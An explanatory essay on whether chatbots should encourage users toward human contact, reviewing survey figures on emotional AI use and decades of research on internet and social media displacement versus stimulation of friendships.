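# Should conversational AI steer users back toward human relationships?

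## The question and the measures needed to answer it

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are computer programs that reply to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. People use them mostly for work, study and looking things up, but many also discuss worries and quarrels with them that they might otherwise have taken to a friend or kept to themselves. The companies that build chatbots therefore have to decide whether the programs should encourage these users to turn to other people.

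For example, a woman who cannot sleep writes to an assistant at one in the morning that she has quarrelled with her oldest friend. The friend made a remark at dinner about her new job, the woman answered sharply, and the friend has since read her messages without replying.

The assistant could just comfort her, agreeing that a silence like this hurts, asking what the friend said, and replying for as long as she keeps typing. It could comfort her and then suggest that a call tomorrow might go better than another text tonight, and offer to help her work out how to begin. Or it could say that it does not advise on personal relationships, tell her to talk to someone she trusts or to a counsellor, and end the conversation.

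None of these responses is obviously wrong. Comfort alone gives her what she came for when nobody else is awake, but it may leave her with less reason to make the call. The suggestion may mend the friendship, or it may strike her as presumptuous. The referral directs her to other people but leaves her with no one to talk to that night. The question is whether an assistant should encourage contact with other people and, if so, when and how.

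Steering means anything an assistant says or does in order to increase a user's contact with, or reliance on, other people. Suggesting that a user call someone and giving her a referral both count, even though the two would feel different to receive. Comforting her does not count by itself. Drafting an apology at her request does not count either, because she already wanted the contact and the assistant is only doing the task she asked for.

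Whether steering a user toward a friend helps her depends largely on what would otherwise happen over the next few weeks. She might have called the friend anyway. An hour with the chatbot might replace an hour with a person, or it might leave her calmer and readier to talk. Researchers disagreed about the same question for the internet. Some proposed a displacement hypothesis, that time online reduces time with other people, and others a stimulation hypothesis, that it adds to such contact. Testing either hypothesis on chatbots requires measuring what a person has lost or gained.

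### Loneliness and isolation

Loneliness is the felt gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. Social isolation is having little contact with others. A widower who eats every dinner alone and likes it that way is isolated without being lonely, and a student with four flatmates can be lonely most evenings. The woman in the example is probably not isolated, since she was out at dinner a few hours ago, but she may well be lonely tonight.

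Isolation is the easier of the two to measure, because researchers can count things: meals eaten alone, say, or meetings per week. For loneliness they have to ask. The usual short instrument is the three-item UCLA loneliness scale, a cut-down version of a 20-item questionnaire from the University of California, Los Angeles. It consists of these questions:

- How often do you feel that you lack companionship?
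- How often do you feel left out?
- How often do you feel isolated from others?

Each answer scores 1 for "hardly ever", 2 for "some of the time" and 3 for "often", so totals run from 3 to 9. Many researchers treat a total of 6 or more as lonely. None of the questions uses the word "lonely", which helps with people who would rather not describe themselves that way. The last question is about feeling "isolated", so a person surrounded by colleagues can truthfully answer "often". The scale is coarse, with only seven possible totals, and it cannot show improvement in someone who already scores 3.

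Loneliness and social isolation both matter for health, and neither is rare. *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study* (Parker, 2026) describes a survey that also found strong links between social isolation and both depression and anxiety. A chatbot can affect loneliness and isolation differently. It might lower a user's loneliness score without leading the user to see anyone more often. It might also persuade the user to call a friend without changing the score, or the score might rise if the call goes badly. A researcher who measures only loneliness or only social contact could mistake either outcome for a clear success or a clear failure.

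### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or many of the personas on Character.AI, is built for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is built for tasks of all kinds.

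That distinction applies to products, but users do not keep to it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) cites an earlier finding that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) that emotional support from AI commonly begins by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the recipient, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor reveals without meaning to how frightened they are. They compare this to the way friendships form at work. They also point out that human support is often missing just when people need it, such as late at night or after a conflict with someone close. Both points apply to the woman with the silent friend, who could have ended up in that conversation without ever installing a companion app.

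### How many people do this

Emotional use accounts for a small share of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that an automated classifier labelled 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations "affective". These were personal exchanges in which users came to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need, for relationship advice, coaching, counselling, company, or romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Shi and colleagues put the affective share at roughly 3% for both ChatGPT and Claude.

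Emotional use of AI looks very different when counted by person. The same paper cites a nationally representative survey in which around 25% of US users said they had turned to AI for emotional support. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a July report from the Oxford Internet Institute, has the fullest recent British figures. It surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 31% used it for personal and emotional support at least occasionally, 25% for deep conversation and 14% for role-play. One in five of the whole sample had tried an AI companion, though nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice.

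The shares are higher still among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 68% had asked AI for advice, 33% had used it as a companion, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. If the last two shares both refer to the whole sample, at least 26% of respondents had both used AI as a companion and had a strong in-person friendship. That is nearly four in five of the companion users, so most of them were not turning to AI because they had no friends.

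The 3% and 31% figures can both be right, mostly because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of users. If every user had 100 conversations a month, and a quarter of users had 12 emotional ones each while the rest had none, then 3% of conversations would be emotional and 25% of users would have had an emotional conversation.

The cut-off for "use" matters nearly as much. In Enock and Margetts's data, 12% of weekly users sought personal support "very often". Including those who answered "occasionally" raises the figure to the headline 31%, and including "very rarely" raises it to 55%. The time window also changes the figure. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that 33% of UK adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

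Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites one survey in which 13% of US teenagers used AI for emotional support and another in which 52% regularly used it for companionship. The research institute RAND asked adolescents and young adults whether they sought a chatbot's advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19% said yes, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. When pollsters asked 11- to 25-year-olds in four European countries about discussing "intimate or personal matters" with a chatbot, nearly half said yes, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). Company figures likewise depend on definitions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled one conversation per user and found that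 in about 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 12%, or under 1% of the total, concerned relationships, the category into which the one-in-the-morning message would most likely fall.

Samples differ as well. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website whose members volunteer for online studies, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot. They cite a 2026 survey for the BBC in which 58% of the UK public had used one and 35% did so weekly. They warn that their overall rates of use are therefore high, and that their results are a better guide to what users do than to how many users there are. Multiplying their 31% by the BBC survey's 35% suggests that about 11% of UK adults use a chatbot weekly and bring it personal matters at least now and then. This rough estimate assumes that weekly users on Prolific resemble weekly users elsewhere,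 which may not be quite true, but it falls between AISI's weekly and yearly figures.

These numbers also go out of date quickly. RAND's 19% was up from about 13% earlier in 2025. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of posts on the ChatGPT Reddit forum about using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025.

### What each kind of study can show

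Prevalence says nothing about effect, and here the design of a study decides what anyone may conclude from it.

A survey taken at one moment can show a correlation, meaning that two things tend to occur in the same people. Gallup's respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who did not. AI companions may have made them lonelier, lonely people may seek out AI companions, or something else may cause both. For example, a teenager who has just moved to a new town may be lonely and also have more empty evenings to fill with a chatbot. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers said they could not tell from their findings which explanation was right. Statisticians can adjust for a third factor like the move only if they measured it.

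A longitudinal study follows the same people over time. If people who used chatbots heavily in January had grown lonelier by June, while people who were lonely in January had not increased their use, that would be evidence that chatbot use causes loneliness. It would not be proof, because a divorce in December could have caused both the heavy use in January and the loneliness in June. Not every trend over time comes from a longitudinal study. The people posting on a forum in 2025 are not the people who posted there in 2023, so the rise in posts about therapy is not evidence that any particular person changed.

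In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants to groups at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce must come from the treatment. Shi and colleagues describe one trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days, on personal, open-ended or non-personal topics. Because everyone used the chatbot, comparing the groups can show the effect of the topic but not the effect of using the chatbot. Measuring the latter requires some participants to go without it. In a deactivation experiment, researchers have randomly chosen users give up a technology for a time and compare them with users who keep it.

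Experiments also have weaknesses. They tend to be short, while friendships fade over years. Using a chatbot for five minutes on request differs from choosing to use one for an hour at one in the morning. The result also always depends on what the comparison group did instead. Anthropic's researchers, writing about people who ask Claude for guidance, identified a similar question that transcripts cannot answer: "who would they have asked instead?" The chatbot may have displaced a sister if the user would otherwise have asked her, but it displaced no one if the user would have asked nobody.

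Studies report results on different scales, so researchers often convert them to standard deviation (SD) units. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average. Suppose it is 2 points on the 3-to-9 loneliness scale. An effect of 0.5 SD is then one point, equivalent to everyone changing one answer from "often" to "some of the time". An effect of 0.1 SD is a fifth of a point, equivalent to only one person in five making that change. If scores follow a bell curve, a 0.1 SD improvement moves the average person from the middle to a better score than about 54% of those who did not get the treatment. With a 0.5 SD improvement, the figure is about 69%.

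By the standard formula, a simple two-group trial needs nearly 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. Dividing 981 people evenly among three topics leaves about 330 in each, enough for the same chance of detecting a difference of slightly over 0.2 SD between two topics. So when a trial of that size finds "no effect" on loneliness, a small effect in either direction is still quite possible.

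An average effect also doesn't show which users changed. If one user in twenty became lonelier by 2 SD, a drastic change, and the other nineteen did not change, the average effect would be 0.1 SD, the same as if every user had changed by a trivial 0.1 SD. An assistant should behave very differently in these two cases, and telling them apart requires results broken down by kind of user.

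## Displacement: online time taken from other people

According to the displacement hypothesis, spending time on a technology, or meeting a need through it, causes people to have less contact with others. A man who spends his evenings online and seldom sees anyone fits the hypothesis only if he would have seen more people without the Internet. If he would have watched television alone, his time online has displaced television rather than time with other people.

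Researchers have meant at least three things by displacement, and a study that tests one of them may have little bearing on the others.

The simplest way online time can harm relationships is by displacing time with other people. An hour online has to come out of something else. The displacement rate is the number of minutes of contact a person loses for each minute online. A rate of 1 means that all the online time would otherwise have gone to other people, while a rate of 0 means that it would all have gone to other things, such as television, chores or sleep.

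Displaced function occurs when something online meets a need, such as for news, advice or consolation, that used to give people a reason to call or visit each other. Suppose a woman used to ring her brother for an hour every Sunday to hear how his children were, and now finds out from two minutes of photographs. She loses 30 minutes of contact for each minute she spends online. A researcher who compared hours online with hours in company would probably miss this, because someone who glances at the photographs loses as much contact as someone who scrolls all evening.

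Online time can also replace strong ties with weak ones without reducing the amount of contact. A strong tie is a close relationship, usually with family or an old friend, and a weak tie is an acquaintance. A teenager who gives up an evening with two close friends for one in a chat room with a dozen strangers talks to more people than he would have otherwise. A loneliness scale could detect this change, which a diary with a single box for "socialising" might miss.

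### HomeNet

The best-known evidence for displacement comes from HomeNet, a field trial by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) describes the trial. In 1995 and 1996 the team gave a computer and Internet access to 93 local families, recruited through high school journalism programmes and community development organisations. Software recorded each person's hours online, email and website visits. Just before they started and again in May 1997, participants completed a survey about how much they talked with their families, how many people they kept up with locally and further away, and their stress, depression and loneliness.

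*Internet Paradox* (1998) reported on 169 people in 73 of the households over their first one to two years online. Those who spent more time online talked less with the family members they lived with, their social circles shrank, and their loneliness and depression rose. The team called this a paradox because these people used the Internet largely to communicate, which normally does people good.

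The press took it up at once, with headlines like "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". The researchers themselves described the effects as "small but reliable", and they were not describing addicts. In a Q&A published by the Markle Foundation, Sara Kiesler explained that the team had found no number of hours at which well-being suddenly dropped. More use went with somewhat worse scores across the whole range.

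Robert Kraut, who led the work with Kiesler, suspected that the trouble came from what people gave up to be online. He thought online contact was easier to get than a dinner party or an evening at a club, and probably worse, so that "the easy is driving out the good". Kiesler gave the example of a teenager typing in his room instead of playing softball with his friends. In both explanations, time online displaces time with other people and weak ties replace strong ones, and HomeNet could not separate these two effects. Kraut admitted that the team did not really understand the mechanism.

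It was also unclear whether the Internet had caused the changes. The researchers surveyed people before they went online and could therefore adjust for how lonely each person was at the start. Kraut argued that this ruled out loneliness as the cause of heavy use. But something else that happened during the trial could have caused both the heavy use and the changes. Leaving home is quite a likely candidate, because the researchers recruited through high schools and some participants left school during the trial. Kraut described students who set up email lists to keep in touch after they moved away to college. A student who leaves home talks less with family, sees local friends less, and has a new reason to write email. That would look like displacement in the data even if email kept the friendships going.

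HomeNet gave every family the Internet, so it had no control group, and the researchers could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. When the same team tried to create a control group for a later study of people who had just bought a computer, 84% of the households without free access had gone online by themselves within six months. According to *The Impact of Internet Use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide*, a report on a related project, critics at the time focused instead on HomeNet's measures of well-being and social involvement, and on whether a few dozen Pittsburgh families could represent anyone else.

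The families began the trial with stronger social ties than the population as a whole. Few of their friends and relatives were online in 1995, so most of their time chatting online was with new people.

### The harms fade

The team surveyed the families again in February 1998, when about half of the participants had been online for nearly three years and the rest for two. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001) reported that the harms had dissipated among the 208 people followed up. The comparison below comes from Kiesler and colleagues.

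| Outcome | Change with more Internet use, first 12–18 months (169 people) | Change with more Internet use, over 2–3 years (208 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Family communication | Fell | No overall effect |
| Local social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Distant social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |
| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
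| Stress | Rose | Rose |

Only the rise in stress lasted. Kraut guessed that the Internet had become one more item on people's to-do lists, in a newspaper interview cited by Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001).

The team's preferred explanation for the rest was that the Internet itself had changed. The number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so participants were much more likely to be able to reach their family and close friends online. Instant messaging had also arrived, making it easier to talk to people they already knew. Alternatively, the participants may have changed, by growing more experienced or losing interest in strangers. Kiesler and colleagues conceded that they could not determine which explanation was right, because they had followed one group of people through a period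 when everything was changing. The first result may also have partly reflected students leaving home, or chance, in which case there was less to explain.

If the team was right about the cause, the follow-up is evidence that the harm came from weak ties rather than displaced time. People had no more hours in the day in 1998 than in 1995, so if being online had harmed them only by taking up time, heavier users should have kept losing touch with family and friends. If the harm came from spending that time with strangers, it should have faded as participants spent more of it with people they already cared about, and this is roughly what happened.

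A related project, HomeNetToo, helps test whether time online displaces time with other people, because its participants hardly used the Internet to communicate. The researchers gave computers and Internet access to 117 adults in a low-income community in the American Midwest, two-thirds of them African-American, and recorded their Internet use for 16 months. Participants averaged 43 minutes online a day but sent only about three emails a week, probably because few people they knew had email. Time online had no detectable effect on depression, the number of close friends, time with family or any other outcome measured.

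So these people spent 43 minutes a day online without any obvious harm to their relationships. This finding deserves only limited weight. By the standard formula, a sample of 117 gives an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation only if it is about 0.26 or stronger. The original HomeNet effects were small, so HomeNetToo could have missed effects of that size. It also lacked a control group, and because its participants rarely talked to anyone online, it could provide almost no evidence about weak ties replacing strong ones.

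### Where the hours came from

At Stanford, the political scientist Norman Nie studied displaced time more directly, by asking people how they spent their days. After his first large survey, of 4,113 American adults in 2000, Stanford University published his conclusion that the longer people were online, "the less time they spend with real human beings". The survey relied on people's own reports of what they had cut back on, which is hard to report because people don't know how they would otherwise have spent an evening.

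A time diary avoids part of the problem because respondents don't have to judge whether the Internet has changed their life. They record what they did in each stretch of a particular day, and the researcher compares the days of people who were online a lot with the days of people who were not. Using diaries, Nie, Hillygus and Erbring found in *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* that people who used the Internet at home spent much less time with friends and family. People who used it at work spent less time with colleagues, but about as much with friends and family as anyone else. Weekend use was associated with a larger loss of family time than weekday use.

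Nie called this "hydraulic" because time that flows into one activity has to flow out of another. In a later Stanford survey of 4,839 people in June 2004, each hour online was associated with 23.5 fewer minutes with family and 10 fewer minutes of television for the average respondent, according to ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time*. As the rate defined above, that is about 0.4 for family and under 0.2 for television. The average user was online for three hours a day, so this would add up to 70 fewer minutes with family.

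That would be an enormous effect, but Nie was comparing different people, or the same sort of people on different days, so Internet use may not have caused the difference. Someone whose family is away for the weekend will have more time alone and will probably spend some of it online. The diary for that Saturday will show many minutes on the Internet and none with family, even though being online didn't cause the family's absence. Someone who lives alone may have days like this all year.

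The difference between home and work use is some evidence against explaining Nie's results by a general dislike of company. If heavy users were simply unsociable, we would expect those who were online a lot at work to see less of their friends too, and they didn't. An empty Saturday could still explain the results, because people going online when they had no plans would also produce a strong link at home and at weekends, and none between work use and family time.

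Other surveys from the period contradicted Nie's. Kiesler and colleagues cite one in which heavy Internet users reported more visits with family and friends than light users did. Such comparisons could keep contradicting each other indefinitely, since both sociable and lonely people have reasons to go online.

### Jeffrey Hall's tests

By the 2010s the worry had moved to social media. Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher at the University of Kansas, thought it was mistaken. Hall, Kearney and Xing tested it on two very different time scales in *Two Tests of Social Displacement through Social Media Use* (2018).

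The longer of the two studies used data on 2,774 members of Generation X from a national study that surveyed the same people each year from 2009 to 2011, as their age group was joining Facebook. The survey asked how often they left the house to see people, visited friends, talked on the phone and went to group meetings. In the shorter study, researchers texted 116 people five times a day for five days and asked what they had been doing in the previous ten minutes. People who had been looking at social media were no less likely to be with someone, or talking to someone close to them, later in the day.

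The long test was less clear-cut than Hall's summary of it. He told the university for *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact* (2018) that neither taking up social media nor using it had "a consistent effect" on direct contact. But people who had adopted social media by 2009 did have less contact with others in 2011. Hall and his co-authors thought this was probably a fluke, because the sample was large and the same people had shown no such difference in 2009 or 2010. They may be right, but a delayed effect is also what one would expect if friendships fade slowly, so the result shouldn't be dismissed. The five-day test can't settle the matter because it was too short to show friendships fading, and Hall and his co-authors named the choice of time scale as an unsolved problem.

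An experiment avoids the problem that people who use social media differ in other ways from people who don't. In *Where Does the Time Go?* (2019), Hall, Johnson and Ross randomly assigned daily users to keep using social media as normal or to give it up for one, two, three or four weeks. Each evening for 28 days, participants recorded how they had divided their waking hours among 19 activities. They also accepted the researchers as friends or followers on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Snapchat, so the researchers could check whether anyone was cheating.

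On days with social media, people used it for an average of 72 minutes. On days without it, they spent more time browsing the rest of the Internet, working, cooking and cleaning, looking after children, driving and sleeping, but no more time with friends or family. They spent less time only on socialising with people at work or school, which is the opposite of what displacement predicts, though the researchers suspected that this was chance. Among the 69 participants who were on social media for part of the month and off it for the rest, the only differences that remained were about half an hour more work and six more minutes of browsing a day while off it.

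The experiment was too weak to prove that the displacement rate for friends and family is about zero, which is what this result implies if taken at face value. The final analysis included 135 of the 232 people who enrolled. Some of the others had stopped filling in their diaries or failed attention checks, and the researchers removed 31 more because they had hardly managed to stay off social media. Randomisation makes groups alike only if people stay in them, and those who can't give up Instagram for a week may be the people whose friendships it affects most. With so few participants, the study could also easily have missed an extra five or ten minutes a day with friends.

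The comments people wrote at the end hint at changes that did not show up in the minutes. Among those who mentioned how connected they felt, about two-thirds thought they had been in touch with others more while they were off social media. One said they had to "actually go out and interact with people or call them up". The remaining third felt more cut off because they no longer knew what their friends were doing.

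The authors also raise a deeper problem, which applies to every experiment of this type. What people do when they stop using a technology may not be what they gave up when they started. If someone got out of the habit of phoning friends in 2012, taking away Facebook for a fortnight in 2017 wouldn't bring the habit back, and the friends would still be on Facebook. An experiment in which one person quits can show how that person spends the free time that week, but not what would have happened if a whole circle of friends had never joined.

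National trends provide some evidence on that larger question, though it is not very clear. In *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*, Hall and Liu (2022) reviewed the research and found very little direct or causal evidence that social media took time from face-to-face contact. They concluded that it most likely took time from other media. The University of Kansas reports in *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says* (2022) that Hall also plotted official time-use figures from the United States, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021. Face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in all three countries, and the decline began well before social media existed.

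Social media can't have started a decline that was already under way, but it could have kept the decline going after other causes weakened. The trend alone can't rule that out. Hall's explanation is that face-to-face time competes mainly with work and commuting. He adds that when the pandemic spared people their commute, they mostly spent the time working, which suggests that more free time may not lead to more friendship.

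### Paying people to quit

The largest experiments came from economists. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money they would want for leaving the site for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. About 61% would accept less than $102, and the researchers randomly chose some of these people to be paid to quit. They checked public profiles to make sure those people stayed away.

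Quitting freed about an hour a day. Unlike the participants in Hall's experiment, who filled the time with other things online, these people also spent less time on the rest of the Internet. They spent more time offline, both watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. Their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 SD.

This is the best evidence that social media displaces some time with other people. It conflicts with Hall's finding but deserves more weight, because its sample was many times larger and far more of the participants did what the researchers asked. It supports only a modest rate of displacement, since part of the hour went to television. The experiment also left out people who wanted more than $102, who may have had the most to lose or gain.

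*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports a similar pair of experiments that Allcott and a larger group of colleagues ran before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some users left their platform for six weeks, while the comparison group left for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved them by 0.041 SD. None of Hall's studies could have detected effects this small. Effects of this size could mean that social media takes a little time from friends, but they could equally mean that people felt better because they had stopped reading about an election.

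A meta-analysis that pooled ten experiments on giving up social media, with 4,674 participants in total, found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or satisfaction with life (Lemahieu et al., 2025). This makes even the small benefit look uncertain. Pooling can hide real differences, because giving up one app for a week may not have the same effect as giving up all of them for a month. The more important limitation for the displacement hypothesis is that these outcomes are all feelings, which can stay the same while contact with other people rises or falls.

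### The version that survived

Time online probably reduces time with other people, but by much less than an hour for each hour online. Nie's rate of 0.4 hours per hour online came from comparisons that could not separate people who went online because they were home alone from people who neglected their families to go online. In experiments, the freed time went largely to work, chores, browsing or television. Some of it probably also goes to friends and family, based on the Facebook experiment before the 2018 midterms, so the rate is likely to be above zero.

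It is plausible that HomeNet's users replaced strong ties with weak ones in its first two years. But that depended on the people they loved not being online yet, which is no longer the case, at least for the Internet in general.

Displaced function, the idea that a new medium replaces whatever met the same need, has held up best, though partly because hardly anyone has tested it on relationships. Earlier media history supports it. Hall, Johnson and Ross recall that when television arrived in the 1950s, Americans went to the cinema much less, and children gave up comics and radio for it. Their own participants, when deprived of social media, turned to the rest of the Internet.

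This also suggests why social media has caused so little measurable loss of time with friends. Hall and his co-authors point out that people spend only a small part of their time on it interacting with anyone, and they compare the rest to people-watching. An hour of people-watching replaces other kinds of watching. It doesn't meet the need that makes someone ring a friend after a bad day, so they still ring. Displaced function predicts a larger loss of contact from a technology that does meet that need, and the studies of social media give little reason to expect otherwise.

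## Stimulation: online contact that adds to offline ties

According to the stimulation hypothesis, using a technology increases the amount or quality of a person's contact with others. Suppose two friends message each other after school. One admits that she is dreading her parents' divorce, which she has never managed to say at school, and they agree to meet on Saturday to talk about it. The messages have stimulated the friendship if she would otherwise have kept this to herself, but not if she would have told her friend in person the next morning anyway.

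In *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (2009), Valkenburg and Peter proposed that online messages improve friendships because people talk more online about feelings, worries and weaknesses that they find hard to reveal. Someone who is typing can't be seen blushing and worries less about the impression they are making. About one in three adolescents, more of them boys than girls, find it easier to disclose things online than in person.

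In the full causal chain, online talk leads friends to confide in each other more, confiding brings them closer and leads them to spend more time together, and good friendships make people more satisfied with their lives. Any of these links could fail. For example, a boy might confide only in people he will never meet, which would not strengthen his existing friendships. Valkenburg and Peter, communication researchers at the University of Amsterdam, tested the chain in parts.

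### The two hypotheses head to head

The best-known of these tests compared stimulation directly with displacement. In *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, Valkenburg and Peter (2007) surveyed 1,210 Dutch Internet users aged 10 to 17 in December 2005. They asked respondents how much time they spent on instant messaging and in public chat rooms, how often they met friends from school or the neighbourhood, how good those friendships were, and how satisfied they were with their lives.

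The researchers modelled the two hypotheses almost identically. In both, online talk changes how much time teenagers spend with their existing friends, which changes the quality of those friendships and, in turn, the teenagers' well-being. The hypotheses differ only in whether online talk increases or reduces that time.

| Link in the chain | Displacement predicts | Stimulation predicts | Found for instant messaging |
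|---|---|---|---|
| Online talk → time with friends | Negative | Positive | 0.15 |
| Time with friends → quality of friendships | Positive | Positive | 0.32 |
| Quality of friendships → life satisfaction | Positive | Positive | 0.16 |

The numbers are standardised coefficients, so the 0.15 means that teenagers who messaged one standard deviation (SD) more than average scored 0.15 SD higher for time with friends. The researchers ran one set of regressions and used the sign of this first coefficient to choose between the hypotheses. It was positive, which favoured stimulation. They did not fit two rival models and compare how well each matched the data.

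The effect was small. An extra 21 hours of messaging a week (one standard deviation, or SD), which is three hours a day, was associated with only a quarter-point increase on a nine-point scale of how often teenagers saw their friends. Multiplying the links in the chain, then adding the direct link between time with friends and life satisfaction, gives an increase in life satisfaction of about 0.03 SD for those three hours a day. The simple correlation between messaging and life satisfaction was about zero.

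Still, the direction of the effect matters. The heavy messagers saw slightly more of their friends. If messaging had displaced time with friends at the rate Nie's survey implied for family, 0.4 hours for each hour online, three extra hours a day would have reduced that time by more than an hour.

Time in public chat rooms had no significant link with time with friends. Valkenburg and Peter attribute this difference from instant messaging to whom the teenagers talked to. 91% often or always used instant messaging to talk to existing friends, while 37% used chat rooms that way. This is plausible, but the teenagers also averaged only 12 minutes a day in chat rooms, compared with more than two hours on instant messaging, so any effect of chat rooms would have been harder to detect.

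### Friends and strangers

Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Internet Communication and Its Relation to Well-Being*, examined online contact with strangers more directly. They surveyed 816 pupils at six Dutch schools and analysed the answers of the 687 who used chat or instant messaging. Their initial result resembled HomeNet's, in that pupils who communicated more online were less satisfied with their lives (coefficient −0.17).

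They also felt closer to their friends (0.17), and pupils who felt closer to their friends were more satisfied (0.20). The negative link between online communication and satisfaction remained after the researchers accounted for closeness. It disappeared only when they also accounted for how often pupils talked online with people they had never met. In that analysis, talking with strangers was associated with lower satisfaction, and online communication in general had only a positive link to satisfaction, through closeness to friends.

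The data give little evidence that strangers were taking the place of friends, as Kraut had suspected in Pittsburgh. Pupils who talked more with strangers felt no less close to their friends (the correlation was −0.02). They were slightly lonelier, so perhaps unhappy pupils went looking for strangers to talk to. The measure of talk with strangers was also poor, because it used only two questions, and the answers to them correlated at just 0.28.

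The link between online talk and good friendships is better supported because it also appeared in a survey of about 2,000 teenagers in Bermuda. The Association for Psychological Science's *Technology in Context* reports that those who communicated more online said they had better friendships and spent more time with those friends offline.

### Why the findings changed after the 1990s

Valkenburg and Peter's 2009 explanation for the reversal is that people's friends were not online yet in the 1990s. In one Israeli study from that period, only 11% of the adolescents used the Internet. Those who did often spent their time in public chat rooms or text-based games called "multi-user dungeons", where they mostly met strangers. Ten years later, the great majority of Western teenagers had access, and they used instant messaging and sites like Facebook mainly to connect with people they knew.

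The HomeNet team had offered much the same explanation for why the harms it had found later faded. Its follow-up mostly showed that the harms to the original novices had gone. The improvements in social connectedness and well-being came from a different group, which the team recruited in 1998. Valkenburg and Peter therefore overstate the reversal when they cite the follow-up as showing that Internet use improved these outcomes among the original novices.

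A later American survey is better evidence that it mattered whom people talked to. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* (Kraut and Burke, 2015) describes the survey, which followed 922 people from a national sample for a year from late 2000. As in Pittsburgh, those who used the Internet more overall became more depressed over the year. When the researchers separated the uses, talking with friends and family was associated with falling depression, while meeting new people or spending time in groups of strangers was associated with rising depression. Looking things up, shopping and entertainment made no significant difference. Everyone was followed over the same year, so the passage of time can't explain why some people became less depressed and others more.

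### Who gains most

A technology that helps the average user may not help someone who has nobody to message. According to the rich-get-richer hypothesis, people who already have strong social ties gain most from a social technology. A popular student, for example, has more people to write to and knows how to keep a conversation going. The social compensation hypothesis predicts that people with few or weak ties gain most, because the technology supplies what they lack. A shy student who struggles to talk in the canteen might do very well online, where he has time to think about each reply.

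The people recruited in 1998 provided early evidence for the rich-get-richer hypothesis. Kraut and colleagues surveyed these 406 people, who had recently bought a computer or a television, three times over a year. A chapter by Kiesler and colleagues describes the study in more detail but gives the number of people as 446. On average, the local and distant social circles of those who used the Internet more grew (0.12 and 0.15), and they had more face-to-face contact with friends and family (0.09). As participants gained access during the year, television was the only home activity that declined overall. Heavier users also became slightly more stressed and were less inclined to stay in Pittsburgh.

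The results differed for extraverts and introverts. For loneliness, the interaction between Internet use and extraversion, which measures how much the effect of Internet use changes with extraversion, was −0.08. Internet use had no significant effect on loneliness on average, so this implies roughly that someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average became 0.08 standard deviations less lonely for each standard deviation of Internet use, while someone equally introverted became lonelier by the same amount. Self-esteem and negative feelings followed the same pattern.

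The evidence on social support is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract reports better outcomes for people with more support and worse outcomes for people with less, but in the chapter, only two of the many outcomes depended significantly on support. Among people who began with more support, heavier use went with larger increases in family communication (0.05) and computer skill (0.10). Kiesler and colleagues point out that the computer skill result may just mean that these people had relatives who could help with the computer.

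Some later work also favours rich-get-richer. In a study that followed 1,312 children, those with strong relationships early in life later communicated more online, which led to closer friendships, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Valkenburg and Peter (2011), in *Online Communication Among Adolescents*, reviewed the research and concluded that rich-get-richer had more support than social compensation.

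Part of their case, however, is about who uses the technology, not who benefits from it. Lonely and socially anxious adolescents talked online less often than other adolescents, although they were more likely to prefer it to talking face to face. This doesn't show that they gained less from each conversation, and they may have gained more.

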